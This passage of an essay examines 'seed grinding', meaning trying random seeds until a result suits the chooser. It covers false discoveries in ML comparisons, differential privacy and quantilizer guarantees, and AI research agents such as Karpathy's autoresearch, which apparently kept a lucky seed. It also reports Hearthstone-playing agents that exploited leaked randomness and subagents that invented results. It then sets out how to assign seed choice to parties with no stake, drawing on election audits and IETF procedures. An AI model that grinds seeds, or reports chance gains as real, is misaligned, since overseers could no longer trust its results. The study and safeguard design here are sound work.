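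Bethard also surveyed how language researchers used seeds. In June 2021 he searched a large archive of the field's papers and read 85 articles from 2015 to 2021 that mentioned both random seeds and neural networks. He judged the use of seeds safe in 37: 12 selected a model by its seed, 13 combined models trained with different seeds, and 12 measured how sensitive a model was to its seed. The other 48 used seeds in ways he considers risky. Half of these fixed a single seed, and half compared methods by varying only the seed.

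The 48 articles can't be counted as cases of seed grinding. Bethard's main worry about a single fixed seed is that it understates what a method can do, because the researcher tried too few seeds. He classed the articles that openly searched for a good seed as safe. His survey also couldn't count searches that researchers didn't mention, and he describes it as illustrative.

When researchers compare two methods, Bethard's advice holds only if both get the same amount of tuning. He cites a 2020 study by Dodge and colleagues in which simpler models with tuned seeds beat the published results of more complex ones on several language tasks. He takes this as a reason to tune seeds, but it is also a reason to be wary of comparisons in which one side had more tries than the other.

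### What happens when only one side chooses

Bao and Bindschaedler simulated such an unequal comparison with their fine-tuned CIFAR-10 models. For each simulated study, they drew 10 of the 500 runs at random and kept the three most accurate as results for a "proposed method". They used three runs drawn at random as the "baseline". Both sets came from the same training method, so every apparent improvement was false.

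They repeated this 1,000 times at each privacy level and applied two tests. Under the simple test, the proposed method counts as better if its average minus its standard deviation exceeds the baseline's average plus the baseline's standard deviation. The other test, a paired t-test with the usual 5% threshold, checks whether a difference is larger than chance would normally produce.

| ε | False discoveries in 1,000, simple test | False discoveries in 1,000, t-test |
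|---|---|---|
| Not private | 345 | 141 |
| 8 | 357 | 153 |
| 4 | 382 | 174 |
| 1 | 397 | 186 |
| 0.5 | 402 | 191 |

With honestly drawn seeds, the researchers would expect about 50 false discoveries. That number comes from the t-test's 5% threshold, so it is a less exact baseline for the simple test. Choosing three runs out of ten made false discoveries about three to four times as common under the t-test. A stricter test reduced the problem but didn't remove it, because the t-test assumes that nobody has selected the runs.

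Even a gain too small to notice could produce false discoveries. Without privacy, the best of all 500 seeds was about 0.01 points more accurate than the average, yet the t-test produced 141 false discoveries. A significance test compares the gap between two methods with the variation between runs, so a tiny gap can be significant if the variation is also tiny.

The simulated researcher always kept the three highest scores. Someone who instead checked every set of three for one that passed the t-test would succeed at least as often. Ten runs contain 120 such sets, so by the same reasoning as for single seeds, choosing among them can make any given outcome up to 120 times more likely (6.9 bits).

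### When the guarantee depends on the randomness

Bao and Bindschaedler also consider the obvious defense of seed selection, which is that people use one particular model, not all the models other seeds would have produced, so they should get the best one. They accept much of this argument for ordinary training, provided nobody is dishonest about the selection, but reject it for private training.

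Differential privacy is a promise about probabilities. Take two sets of training data that differ by one person's record. For any set of possible outcomes S, private training must satisfy:

probability of S with the record ≤ e^ε × (probability of S without it) + δ

Here e is about 2.718 and δ is a very small allowance for failure. At ε = 0.5, adding someone's record can make an outcome at most about 1.65 times as likely, apart from that allowance. An observer who sees the outcome therefore learns little about whether the record was included. Taylor's cap for the quantilizer similarly limits how many times likelier an outcome can be under one distribution than under another.

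The promise holds only if the noise is unpredictable. Suppose a hospital adds noise to its count of patients with a certain disease and publishes the result, 52. Anyone who learns the seed can run the generator, find that the noise was +3 and recover the true count of 49. If they already know every patient's diagnosis but one, they can then work out the last. Choosing among seeds also leaks information. If the hospital tried ten seeds and kept the one that gave the least noise, a reader who knows this can tell that the true count is probably very close to 52.

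Bao and Bindschaedler conclude that the privacy guarantee breaks if the seed is fixed or selected by any criterion that an adversary knows or can copy. Even with a secret criterion, extra runs weaken the guarantee because each one uses the same private data. Under the simplest accounting rule, their ε values add up. A developer who trains ten models at ε = 0.5 and publishes the most accurate would have to report ε = 5, which allows the two probabilities that the guarantee compares to differ by a factor of about 148 instead of 1.65. This factor grows 90-fold, whereas ten tries raise a quantilizer's cap at most tenfold, because selection can raise one of the two probabilities while lowering the other.

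Tuning a seed can therefore be sound when only the resulting model matters and someone runs a new test on that model. But if a guarantee depends on the randomness itself, tuning the seed is unsound because it departs from the procedure the guarantee assumes.

A quantilizer's guarantee is of this kind, because it covers the random draw and not the particular plan selected. Testing the selected plan again would help only if the test could detect the harm. An operator with such a test could have used it to remove the plan before the draw, and would have had less need to choose at random.

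### An agent that kept a new seed as an improvement

AI agents now run many machine-learning experiments, and they can change the seed as easily as any other part of the code. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a program that runs an agent in a loop. The agent edits the training code of a small language model, trains the model for five minutes and keeps the edit only if the score on validation data improves.

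One of the edits the agent kept was apparently a new seed. In a Hacker News thread started by simonpure, a commenter pointed out that the last improvement in Karpathy's plot of results was titled "random seed 42 -> 137". Karpathy later reported that seed 137 hadn't helped in another session. *Auto-research*, a newsletter post by adlrocha, quotes Karpathy's comment that "These things are fragile" and notes that some other improvements also failed to carry over from one session to the next.

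Under Bethard's rule, keeping seed 137 would be reasonable if Karpathy wanted only that one model and tested it on fresh data. But a research loop is supposed to find changes that improve training in general, and a lucky seed doesn't help with that because its result doesn't predict how the next model will turn out.

An agent may look for lucky seeds without being told to. Karpathy wrote in the thread that he had deliberately given the agent little guidance because he wanted to see what it would do by default. He also said that the agent can modify code in any way, so it is no longer limited to tuning a fixed list of settings. A designer who gives an agent this freedom has to assume that it may change the seed. Fortune (2026) reported that critics saw the project as a partial rediscovery of AutoML, an older family of methods that also run experiments in an optimization loop, often with random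 variations. Any such loop, with or without a language model, will keep a lucky seed if it can vary the seed.

An AI research agent can mistake chance for progress even if it never changes the seed. Suppose it tries 100 edits that have no effect, while scores vary by chance from run to run, and it keeps an edit whenever the score beats the best so far. The first edit has a 1/2 chance of beating the original run, the second has a 1/3 chance of beating both earlier runs, and so on. The expected number of kept edits is 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/101, or about 4.2. A plot of this session would show the error falling steadily, with about four worthless edits labeled as improvements.

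The record of kept edits therefore can't separate real gains from luck. Even so, according to adlrocha, a set of the loop's edits together cut the time to train a model to the level of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. VentureBeat reported a related worry among users that running so many experiments on the same validation data could "spoil" it, because the agent would end up fitting its choices to those particular examples.

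In a July 2026 talk, *the era of (auto) research*, Bakouch described agents that compete to set training records on a computing cluster. A record counts only if it passes a statistical threshold meant to rule out seed optimization. Such a threshold must account for the number of attempts, because if agents submit 100 worthless changes and each has a 5% chance of passing, about five will pass.

### Luck and a leak in the Hearthstone project

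A larger project measured how much of a selected gain disappears. In *Build, Don't Play*, Ma and Wang (2026) had a team of AI agents build a program that plays Hearthstone Battlegrounds, an eight-player online game with random shops and battles. The agents ran about 10,000 experiments in 20 days and delivered 23 versions of the program, the last of which played as well as the best players on its server. The agents trained and tested these versions in a simulator they had also built. One seeded generator supplies all the simulator's randomness, so the same seed and the same moves reproduce a game exactly.

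At one stage the agents compared many saved snapshots of the program and chose the one with the best results on one set of seeds. It appeared to be 1.2 to 2.1 points better, but on seeds not used in the choice it was 0.7 points worse. Ma and Wang call this the winner's curse, and Khalaf and colleagues make the same comparison for best-of-n. The agents kept the seeds fixed and chose among programs, which is the reverse of seed grinding, but the effect is the same. The project then required agents to recheck each new version on seeds they hadn't used to select it before delivering it.

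A much larger error came from a search the agents added, which copied a game in progress, tried out moves in the copies and picked the move that turned out best. The search seemed to raise the program's share of first places by 23.6 percentage points, about as much as the program's real gain between its eleventh version and its last (23.0 points). But each copy included the current state of the random generator, so the search tested moves against the actual upcoming shop offers and battle results. When the agents gave every copy a new seed, the measured change was −0.65 points, with a margin of error of 1.14, which is consistent with no effect.

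In this case the search varied the moves, not the seed of the real game, and each move it tested in a copy of the game was a try. In a draw among certified plans, an operator who learns the generator's state too early could likewise renumber the list of plans or wait until the next number suits them.

Ma and Wang report both problems as mistakes that the project's own checks caught, and nothing in their account suggests the agents meant to cheat. The agents were looking for higher scores, which both lucky snapshots and leaked futures provided. Engineers routinely copy a running program along with its random state because this makes tests repeatable. The project now requires agents to reseed copied games.

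### Agents that reported their failures

Other studies found that agents behaved better than people had expected. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional computing power for experiments. The papers' authors graded the results and rejected both.

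The researchers then read the agents' logs and code and found no reward hacking, which they defined as hiding or misrepresenting experiments or data to support a more compelling conclusion. The agents began with more appealing claims and dropped them when the evidence for them didn't hold up. Of 11 collaborators who made predictions beforehand, 7 expected the agents to cherry-pick results or try different analyses until one looked significant. Subagents, which the main agent assigns to parts of the work, invented or misstated results in five cases, but the main agent caught every one.

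This is evidence against the assumption that agents always game their results, but it is limited. It comes from two main runs, two pilot runs and one repeat with a different model, and the agents knew that reviewers would judge their papers. They also had no single number to improve, unlike the agent in Karpathy's loop. Most importantly for seed selection, the definition of reward hacking covers only deception. Karpathy's agent labeled its seed change openly, so a reviewer using this definition wouldn't flag it, even though an agent that reports everything it did can still mistake luck for an improvement.

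Kirgis and colleagues did see a different kind of selective judgment. Both agents could consult several AI reviewers. The agents' own review tool never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds of revision, but the most lenient outside reviewer recommended accepting some early drafts. Both agents gave that verdict too much weight and cited it in their final reports.

Stricter procedures seem to help. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*, built a research loop for robot navigation modeled on autoresearch. They write that agents in loops with a single score are known to game it by changing seeds or narrowing the validation data, though they cite no case. Before each experiment, their agents must write down a prediction and what would refute it, and they can't revise either afterward. They ran the loop twice, with 79 experiments in total, and found no violations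 when they audited all 22 lines of research. In one line, the agent recorded a 2.6-point gain as a failure because it had predicted 3.

Some selection remained because, to save computing time, the agents ran each experiment with one seed and added two more only if the first result looked promising. The final average included the first result, so it kept a third of any luck that had made that result look promising. Zhang and colleagues' highest score, 92.43, also came from the best of five settings, which they had compared on the same tests that produced the score. They disclosed this and warned that their margin of error doesn't account for it.

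### Errors that new seeds don't reveal

Rerunning on new seeds exposes a lucky score, but not one that is wrong in the same way every time. The tenth version of the Hearthstone program took first place in 24.2% of simulated test games, compared with 12.8% for its predecessor. Against human players online, its rating fell from 8,968 to 7,658 within 32 games. Technical failures in the game software affected 18 of those games and explain part of the fall. The agents traced the rest to weak play in the early and middle stages of the game, which the simulated test didn't reveal and wouldn't have revealed with more seeds.

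The fall in true quality that Khalaf and colleagues describe for best-of-n also involves errors of this persistent kind. An operator who grinds seeds for a high score sees only the score, so they can't tell when further tries have begun to do harm. With the Hearthstone agents, the harm showed up when they lost some real games. An operator can't safely test a plan that way if carrying it out might cause permanent damage.

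## Deciding who may supply the seed

If a pick can do permanent damage, the limit on tries has to hold before anyone acts on the pick. The simplest way to enforce that limit is to prevent anyone with a stake from being the seed chooser. The seed chooser is the person, body or process whose input fixes the seed, and a stake is any interest in which option the draw selects. A seed chooser with a stake can try seeds with little effort and leave no record of the discarded ones.

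*Accountable Algorithms* (2016), by Kroll, Huey and colleagues, examines how governments can show that automated decisions followed the announced rules. They note that when a decision depends on a random value, every outcome that some value could have produced must count as valid. Even if a coin lands heads 99 times out of 100, nobody can show that a decision based on tails was improper. A corrupt official can flip many coins and match the flips to the decisions, or rerun a program until it gives the preferred output. Publishing the code, inputs and results doesn't rule this out.

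Honest operators suffer too, because they can't prove that they didn't try many seeds and pick one they liked. The US Diversity Visa Lottery awards 50,000 permanent resident visas a year. According to Kroll and colleagues, some applicants suspect the government of rigging it, and winners may face reprisals from people who see a visa as a sign of secret collaboration with the United States. An operator who never controlled the seed can answer such suspicions. Kroll and colleagues therefore require random inputs to be "beyond the control of any interested party".

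### What happens when people can foresee a random assignment

Many clinical trials have relied on good faith, so they provide evidence about how far it can be trusted. In a randomized trial, chance decides whether each patient gets the new treatment or the alternative. According to *Mechanisms and direction of allocation bias in randomised clinical trials*, a statistician drew up the random assignments for the British streptomycin trial of 1948, and numbered, sealed envelopes hid them from the doctors who enrolled patients.

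A doctor who can foresee the next assignment can influence which patient receives it, even though they can't change the assignment itself. For example, a doctor who believes in the new treatment may hold back a very sick patient until the next slot is for the alternative. Each patient considered for a known slot is then a try. At training workshops, physicians have anonymously described holding assignment envelopes up to the light and searching a lead researcher's office for the code.

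Schulz, Chalmers and colleagues (1995), in *Empirical evidence of bias*, compared 250 trials from 33 meta-analyses (studies that pool trials of the same treatment). They measured each effect as an odds ratio, the odds of an outcome with the treatment divided by the odds without it. Trials that hid the assignments inadequately exaggerated odds ratios by 41% compared with trials that hid them well. The exaggeration was 30% in trials whose published reports left the method unclear. Both figures allow for other differences in trial quality.

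Later estimates are much smaller. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (Page, Higgins and colleagues, 2016) pooled seven such comparisons. Odds ratios in trials with inadequate or unclear concealment averaged 0.90 times those in well-concealed trials, with a margin of error from 0.84 to 0.97. If well-concealed trials gave an odds ratio of 0.80, meaning that the treatment cut the odds of a bad outcome by 20%, poorly concealed trials would show a cut of 28% at the 2016 average and 53% at the 41% exaggeration in the 1995 study.

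The exaggeration linked to poor concealment also varies by field and type of outcome. *Trial-level characteristics associate with treatment effect estimates*, a review, found a significant link between poor or unclear concealment and larger effects in 11 of 18 studies of yes-or-no outcomes, but in only one of six studies of outcomes measured on a scale. *Empirical evidence of study design biases in nutrition randomised controlled trials* found no exaggeration on average.

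These studies compare results rather than observe cheating directly, so some of the difference may have other causes. They still give a reason to remove the opportunity to cheat, since the people involved were mostly doctors running trials meant to find out what works. The sizes of the differences don't carry over to seed grinding, because a recruiter can choose only among the patients who turn up, while someone choosing a seed can test as many as the computer allows.

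### Which roles one party may combine

A draw involves six roles. The table shows how someone with a stake could abuse each one, and who may hold it.

| Role | Possible abuse | Who may hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing options | Reordering the list to suit a known seed | The AI system or its developer |
| Scoring options | Moving a favorite above the cutoff once the seed is known | The proposer or, better, a separate checker |
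| Supplying the seed | Trying many seeds and keeping one | Someone with no stake who neither proposes, scores nor acts |
| Computing the pick | Rerunning the program or misreporting its output | Anyone, provided that others can repeat the calculation |
| Acting on the pick | Carrying out a different option, or calling the draw invalid | The AI system, its developer or the customer |
| Checking the draw | Overlooking any of these abuses | Someone who held none of the other roles |

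One party can both propose and score the options without gaining extra tries at the random pick, as long as the list and scores are final before that party can learn the seed. A separate scorer is still useful for catching bad options, but that is a separate problem from seed grinding. The party that proposed the options can also act on the pick.

Computing the pick is the easiest role to assign, because the same list, rule and seed always give the same result. Kroll and colleagues recommend making software derive all its random choices from one small recorded seed, so that others can replay the decision. The visa lottery's software instead took random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could repeat a draw. The researchers propose a redesign in which the State Department still handles the applications, runs the software and issues the visas, but independent organizations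 or a public ceremony supply random values that the department can't control.

The redesign also needs more than an independent seed. If the department published only record numbers to protect applicants' privacy, it could wait for the draw and then assign the winning numbers to people it favored. It could also add fake applications and give away any place they won. The proposer therefore has to commit to the whole list before the seed exists.

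An outside body that supplies the seed can help check the rest of the calculation, but it can't vouch for its own seed. Another party has to confirm where the seed came from.

### A test for stake

A candidate for seed chooser has a stake if it would gain or lose anything from the draw selecting one option that could be on the list instead of another. The gain could be money, a better reputation, less work or a higher score. The candidate also has a stake if the change would matter to someone who pays it, employs it or can punish it. Wanting the draw to be fair is not a stake, because it doesn't favor any option.

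**The AI system** is not a suitable source for the seed. If it ranks options by score, it favors the top-scoring ones, and the random draw is meant to restrain that preference. Training may also have given it other preferences that nobody has noticed.

**The developer** is usually unsuitable to supply the seed, because it benefits when its system picks cheap or impressive plans. Sincere concern for safety doesn't solve the problem, because rerunning the selection with a new seed gives the developer a second try even when its motives are good.

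**The customer** is unsuitable to supply the seed because it receives the plan and pays for it. This is true even if the customer would suffer all the hidden harm, since it can see each plan's price but not which plan is dangerous.

**A regulator** is suitable only if it has no stake in which option is chosen. If an AI system is choosing among maintenance schedules for a factory, the safety agency may have no reason to prefer one certified schedule to another. The agency is unsuitable if one option would embarrass it, create work for it or help an industry that it promotes. In the visa lottery, applicants suspect the government body that runs the draw of having favorites.

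**A paid outside auditor** should not supply the seed if the developer can withhold the fee or hire a different auditor next year because it dislikes a pick. The auditor can supply the seed if its fee is fixed in advance, someone other than the developer hires and dismisses it, and none of its other business depends on the result.

A candidate that passes the test should still not see the list before supplying the seed. Without the list, the candidate can't find out what a seed would select, and so can do little to act on a stake that the test missed. The test is still necessary because an outsider can rarely confirm that nobody shared the list.

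### When the AI system writes or runs the code

An AI system that handles the code for a draw can end up choosing the seed even if no one gave it that job. The code could run the generator several times and return the pick the system prefers. It could take the seed from the computer's clock and wait for a suitable moment. It could also use a generator so weak, like the multiply-by-387 rule, that anyone can calculate a seed for a desired pick. None of this requires a plan to deceive, as the apparent seed change in Karpathy's autoresearch loop shows.

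Human insiders have exploited similar access. Kroll and colleagues cite an employee of the Multi-State Lottery Association, which ran the American lottery Hot Lotto, who installed software on the system that controlled the drawing and used what it revealed to buy winning tickets. The association was supposed to be neutral, but the employee had a stake in the result and access to the code. A review that checks only the official supplier of the seed would miss such a person.

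The safest design gives the draw program two inputs, a final list and a seed from outside, and no other source of randomness. The AI system can run this program because anyone with the inputs can repeat the calculation on another computer and expose a false result. It can even write a first version, as long as independent reviewers check the code before the draw. Reviewers also need to know that the code they checked is the code that ran. Many US jurisdictions require voting software to be certified before use, yet Kroll and colleagues report that updated, uncertified versions have often replaced it. Repeating the draw with a separate copy of the approved program addresses this problem.

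### One disinterested chooser

The simplest arrangement is to appoint one person or organization with no stake in the result to choose the seed. This takes few resources and can be fast, and everyone knows whom to blame if something goes wrong. But if the chooser is dishonest and learns what is on the list, nothing limits how many seeds they can try.

Election audits show how hard it is to make a single office trustworthy to everyone. Officials check a random sample of paper ballots against the machine count, and anyone who can predict the sample can cheat where the ballots won't be checked. Cordero (2006) reported in *Election Audits* that none of the US states requiring these audits specified how to make the random selection. Some counties used software, which the public couldn't observe. Cordero, David Wagner and David Dill proposed physical methods such as dice. Some officials embraced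 dice, while others worried about the association with gambling.

Dice have since become part of official practice, but states differ in who rolls them. Votebeat (2022) described employees of Pennsylvania's Department of State taking turns rolling a ten-sided die to produce the seed for an election audit. The department benefits if the audit finds no problems, so under a strict test its employees have a stake in the result. This doesn't suggest that any of them cheated, and a die rolled in front of witnesses is much harder to grind than a seed typed in an office.

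*California Regulations § 20120 Random Seed* (2020) instead requires the official to pick people at random from those who attend a public meeting, announced at least five days ahead. They take turns rolling a die, and anyone present may film them. Staff may also take turns, and if no one from the public comes, the official can roll the die or appoint someone to do it. The Orange County Registrar of Voters' *Risk Limiting Audit Random Seed* page gives a 20-digit seed that many people rolled, which observers can use to reproduce the sample of ballots.

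### Combining several contributions

One honest person isn't necessarily enough when several people share the work. *In Defense of Pseudorandom Sample Selection*, by Calandrino, Halderman and Felten, describes a dice method from Cordero, Wagner and Dill in which each official rolls one die for one digit of the number to audit. Suppose the numbers have four digits and one official can stop a die from landing below 5. Whichever digit that die sets, the draw will never select a number whose digits are all below 5, such as 1,420. A cheat is therefore safe with 625 of the 10,000 numbers.

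A better method mixes the contributions so that each one affects the whole result. Suppose three parties each choose a number from 0 to 7, add the numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by 8. Remainders 1 to 7 select the options with those numbers, and 0 selects option 8. If one party chooses at random and keeps its number secret, all eight results are equally likely, whatever the others choose.

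Calandrino and colleagues designed such a method for election audits. Each participant privately rolls five ten-sided dice ten times, writes down the 50 digits and puts the sheet in a signed, sealed envelope. The envelopes go into a transparent locked box. Officials later open them in public, and a computer combines the digits into a seed for a cryptographic generator. Observers can photograph the sheets and repeat the calculation at home, so they don't have to trust the computer. A voter who trusts even one participant can trust the seed, provided that nobody else learns that participant's digits early.

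The envelopes matter because the last party to speak would otherwise control the draw. If the first two parties announce 3 and 6, their total leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 8. A third party who wants option 5 can then say 4. Commit-then-reveal prevents this by making everyone fix a number before anyone discloses one.

Parties in different places can commit digitally. Each adds a long random string to its number, feeds both into a hash function and publishes the output. The others can't work out the number from this output, and the party can't find a different number that produces the same output. After everyone has committed, each party reveals its number and string, and the others run the hash function again to check them. Without the random string, the others could hash all eight possible numbers and see which one matched.

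### How withholding gives colluders extra tries

A commitment stops a party from changing its number but doesn't force the party to reveal it. Kroll and colleagues note that a party can refuse to open its commitment, or may have made one that it can't open. In either case, everyone can see that something went wrong, but they can't tell why.

Suppose the rule is to leave out any missing number and combine the rest. A group of k colluding parties waits until all the honest parties have revealed their numbers. Each colluder can then reveal or withhold, so the group can calculate the results of all 2^k combinations before choosing one. This gives the group at most 2^k tries, or k bits of selection.

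For example, suppose the honest participants' numbers leave a remainder of 1 and two colluders have committed to 4 and 6. If both withhold their numbers, the draw selects option 1. Revealing only the 4 gives option 5, revealing only the 6 gives option 7, and revealing both gives option 3. If they want option 5, they withhold the 6. With ten colluders there are up to 1,024 combinations, so the cap on the probability ratio for a 0.1-quantilizer rises from 10 to 10,240.

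Simple addition makes things worse, because colluders can plan their numbers. Three colluders who commit to 1, 2 and 4 can add any amount from 0 to 7 by choosing which numbers to reveal, so they can always get the option they want. If the parties instead hash all the revealed numbers and strings together, the colluders can't plan the eight results. Their chance of getting a particular option falls to about 66%, the same as for eight ordinary tries.

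The number of tries also depends on what happens after someone withholds:

| Rule after a party withholds | Most tries for k colluders | With ten colluders |
|---|---|---|
| Start again with the same parties | No limit | No limit |
| Combine the remaining numbers | 2^k | 1,024 tries (10 bits) |
| Exclude that party and start again with new numbers | k + 1 | 11 tries (3.5 bits) |
| Cancel the draw for good and carry out no option | 1 | 1 try (0 bits) |

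Excluding the party works better than combining the remaining numbers because each colluder can reject only one result, and the group has to decide whether to reject it before seeing the next. But the honest parties have to come back for each new round, and an honest party that loses its connection is excluded too.

Canceling the draw lets a colluder block any plan but doesn't make any plan more likely. It is the strongest rule where doing nothing is safe, but it fails if the operator draws again from the same list the next day, since that would be another try.

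Paper envelopes avoid most of this problem, because officials open them whether or not the participants still want them to. The weak point is then whoever guards the box. If the handwriting is unclear, a participant can also dispute how to read their number once the others are known, so Calandrino and colleagues suggest forms with bubbles to fill in.

### Cleve's limit on fair coin tossing

No exchange of messages can completely remove the advantage of quitting early if half or more of the parties may be dishonest and the honest ones must still produce a result. Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, proved this for a coin toss, the simplest possible draw. Two parties exchange messages for r rounds, and if one quits, the other has to settle on heads or tails alone. Whatever the procedure, a party can make one side of the coin come up too often. Moran, Naor and Segev, in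 *An Optimally Fair Coin Toss*, give the minimum size of this bias:

bias ≥ 1 / (8r + 2)

A cheat can therefore raise the chance of some result from 50% to at least 51.2% with ten rounds, or to at least 50.1% with 100 rounds.

The proof starts with the answer each party would give if the other quit at a given point. The two answers are independent before any messages are sent, but they must agree by the end. Agreement must therefore build up over the rounds, and at some point one party's answer predicts the final result better than the other's does. That party can continue if it likes its answer and quit if it doesn't. Cleve described 4r + 1 simple ways of cheating along these lines and showed that their average bias is at least the amount above, so at least one of them achieves it.

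Basic commit-then-reveal allows much more bias than this minimum. If the last party to reveal wants heads, it can reveal when the result is heads and otherwise withhold, which makes the other party toss again alone. This raises its chance of heads from 50% to 75%. Repeating the toss and taking the majority reduces the bias, but only in proportion to the square root of the number of rounds. Moran and colleagues built a procedure that gets within about a factor of two of the minimum, under standard cryptographic assumptions. *Tighter Bounds on Multi-Party Coin Flipping via Augmented Weak Martingales* (2021) reports that researchers had nearly matched the minimum for three parties, but that a large gap remained for many parties.

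There are practical ways around the limit. If most parties are honest, a completely fair toss is possible. For example, each party can split its number into pieces and give them to the others, so that any majority can rebuild a number that someone withholds. Canceling the draw also avoids the limit, because the honest parties no longer have to produce a result. The parties can also use randomness from outside the group.

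Each new contributor makes it more likely that at least one is honest, but is also another party that could withhold its contribution. A few contributors with opposing interests are better than a large group whose members might all work for the same company.

### Using a public source

The third arrangement takes the seed from a source that nobody in the process controls, such as a state lottery or a public randomness service. The operator doesn't need to recruit anyone, and the people who run the source usually don't know about the selection. The operator must still name the source and specify exactly which future number it will use. Otherwise it can look through numbers already published and use one that gives the result it wants.

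No public source has everyone's trust. Kroll and colleagues mention weighted dice and lottery balls chilled so that a helper can pick them out by touch. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs a randomness beacon, but some people distrust it because the institute earlier published a standard for generating random numbers that very likely contained a back door for the National Security Agency. An honest source can also use a faulty method. The 1969 draft lottery, which selected men by birthday, turned out to be biased by month of birth.

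Kroll and colleagues suggest combining several sources so that more people will trust the seed. These include a value from a trusted third party, a value the decision-maker committed to long before, and an unchangeable identifier for the case. The early commitment is essential because a decision-maker who could choose its value after seeing the third party's could still grind seeds.

For most draws, a public source named in advance is the best choice, because no participant can try out different seeds or withhold one. Where the possible harm is great, the operator can also mix in a number committed to beforehand by a party likely to object to a bad pick. If the rule is to go ahead without the number when that party withholds it, the party gains at most one bit of influence, a choice between two seeds.

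### Cost and delay

Having an outsider choose the seed takes less time and money than it first appears, because the developer can still propose, score and carry out the plans, and one seed can settle any number of choices. Calandrino and colleagues estimate that rolling dice separately for nearly 400 audit units would take over half an hour, even at five seconds a roll. Their method needs 50 digits from each participant, however large the sample. *A “Sum of Square Roots” (SSR) Pseudorandom Sampling Method For Election Audits* (Rivest, 2008) describes a way to give every precinct its own random number from a single public roll of 15 dice.

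A public ceremony with five days' notice won't work for an AI system that makes a thousand choices a day. Instead, a disinterested body could keep a master seed secret and use it to generate a seed for each draw, which it would release only after the list is final. A verifiable random function, a cryptographic tool that lets the holder of a secret prove it calculated a number correctly, would prevent the body from substituting another seed. The body could still refuse to release a seed, so the draw also needs a rule for refusals.

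Some systems have to act within a fraction of a second and can't wait for a seed from outside. They could carry a supply of sealed seeds, but their safety would then depend on the seal. If neither approach is practical, the designer should assume that the system can grind seeds, and should calculate the risk using a large n. If even that risk is tolerable, for example because every option is easy to reverse, there is little reason to obtain an independent seed.

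### Bribery and collusion

An outsider can take a bribe or secretly side with the developer. The Hot Lotto case shows that even someone who works for a neutral body can be dishonest. If only one person chooses the seed, and that person is secretly helping the developer and also gets the list, the separation achieves nothing.

Separation still makes cheating harder. A developer who controls the seed can grind alone, but if someone else controls it, the developer has to find a willing partner, send them the list and agree on a payment, and either of them may later confess or leave evidence. A briber also has to know whom to approach, and under California's rule nobody knows who will roll the dice until the official picks people at the meeting.

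When a seed combines numbers from several contributors, a briber must corrupt all of them to control it fully. Under the rule that combines the remaining numbers, bribing three of ten contributors allows at most eight tries. Bribing all ten removes the limit, because they can agree on their numbers before they commit. The contributors should therefore not share an employer, a funder or a computer system, since whoever controls what they share may be able to corrupt them all at once.

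Fines can discourage withholding, because everyone can see who failed to reveal. A deposit works if losing it would cost a cheater more than they could gain by changing the pick. That is hard to guarantee when the options differ in value by millions of dollars, or when the potential cheater is an AI system that losing money wouldn't deter. In those cases, a public source of random numbers is safer than any group of people the developer could influence, especially if many others rely on the same numbers and watch for tampering.

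## Running a draw that allows only one try

Taking the seed from an outside source stops the operator from choosing it, but the pick also depends on the list of options, their scores, the cutoff, the program and the rule that turns a seed into an option. An operator who knows the seed and can still change any of these can keep making changes and checking the result. Making everything else final before anyone can know the seed limits the draw to one try.

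### The procedure in order

1. Publish the numbered list of options, their scores, and q or the threshold. The operator then can't reorder the list, add entries or lift a favorite above the cutoff to suit a known seed.
2. Publish the exact program, the rule from seed to option, and the future public number that will supply the seed. This prevents a later switch to another generator, and a search through old numbers for a good one.
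3. Publish rules for everything that could go wrong, such as a late lottery, a crashed computer or an option that turns out to be impossible. Without such rules the operator has to decide after seeing a result, and each decision can be a try.
4. Allow time for objections, then close the list. An objection that arrives after the seed is a way to ask for a different pick.
5. Obtain the seed.
6. Run the program once. If it crashes, run it again with exactly the same inputs, which must give the same pick.
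7. Publish the seed, the pick and everything that someone else needs to repeat the calculation. This exposes a false result or an unannounced change.
8. Carry out the pick, or cancel the draw for good. Quietly carrying out a different option would make the earlier steps pointless.

If the plans are confidential, the operator can instead publish a hash of the file combined with a random string, as in commit-then-reveal, and show the file to an auditor later.

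The list may itself be randomly generated. An operator who samples 1,000 plans from the base distribution could generate 50 such lists and publish the one with a favorite near the top, which amounts to 50 tries before the seed exists. To prevent this, the operator can sample the plans using a separate, earlier seed from an outside source. Or the operator can publish the sampling program and run it only after the main seed arrives, but then nobody can review the plans before the draw.

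The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, uses a procedure much like this one. Each year it picks the ten voting members of its nominations committee at random from a pool of volunteers. *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection* (Eastlake, 2004) describes the method. The administrator publishes a numbered list of volunteers and names future lottery draws. A program then hashes the winning numbers to select the members, and anyone can repeat the calculation.

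Eastlake recommends lotteries and warns against stock prices, because a trading halt, a merger or a change in rounding can leave people arguing about the correct number. Three or four sources are enough, and each extra one might be late or canceled. The last source should supply a lot of the randomness. Otherwise, someone who already knows the other numbers and has a little influence over the last one could work out which values would help and push for one of them.

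The seed also needs far more possible values than the list has options. Suppose the list has eight plans and only 100 seeds are possible. Before publishing anything, the operator can run the program on all 100 seeds for several hundred different orders of the list. On average, a favored plan wins with 12 or 13 of the seeds, but the operator can probably find an order in which it wins with 20 or more. With billions of possible seeds, searching for a better order gains the operator almost nothing.

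The IETF still adjusts the timing of its draw. According to the IETF's *NomCom 2025-2026 Volunteer Selection Process* (2025), the chair moved every seed source to a date after the period for contesting the list, in response to feedback. That period ended on July 7, and the four lotteries took place on July 8 and 9. The next year, the chair announced the final list on July 8 and named four lottery draws dated July 8 to 11, according to the IETF's *NomCom 2026-2027 Volunteer Selection Process* (2026).

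### Changes that amount to a new seed

Even a tiny change to the input of a hash function gives an unrelated result. Changing the divisor that turns this result into a position on the list has a similar effect. Eastlake's worked example has a made-up list of 25 names. The program divides the first hash value by the number of names and adds 1 to the remainder, which selects name 17. Here is what the same hash value selects if the administrator changes the length of the list:

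| Change | Names on the list | First name selected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 17 |
| Delete the last name | 24 | 18 |
| Add one name at the end | 26 | 22 |
| Add two names at the end | 27 | 9 |

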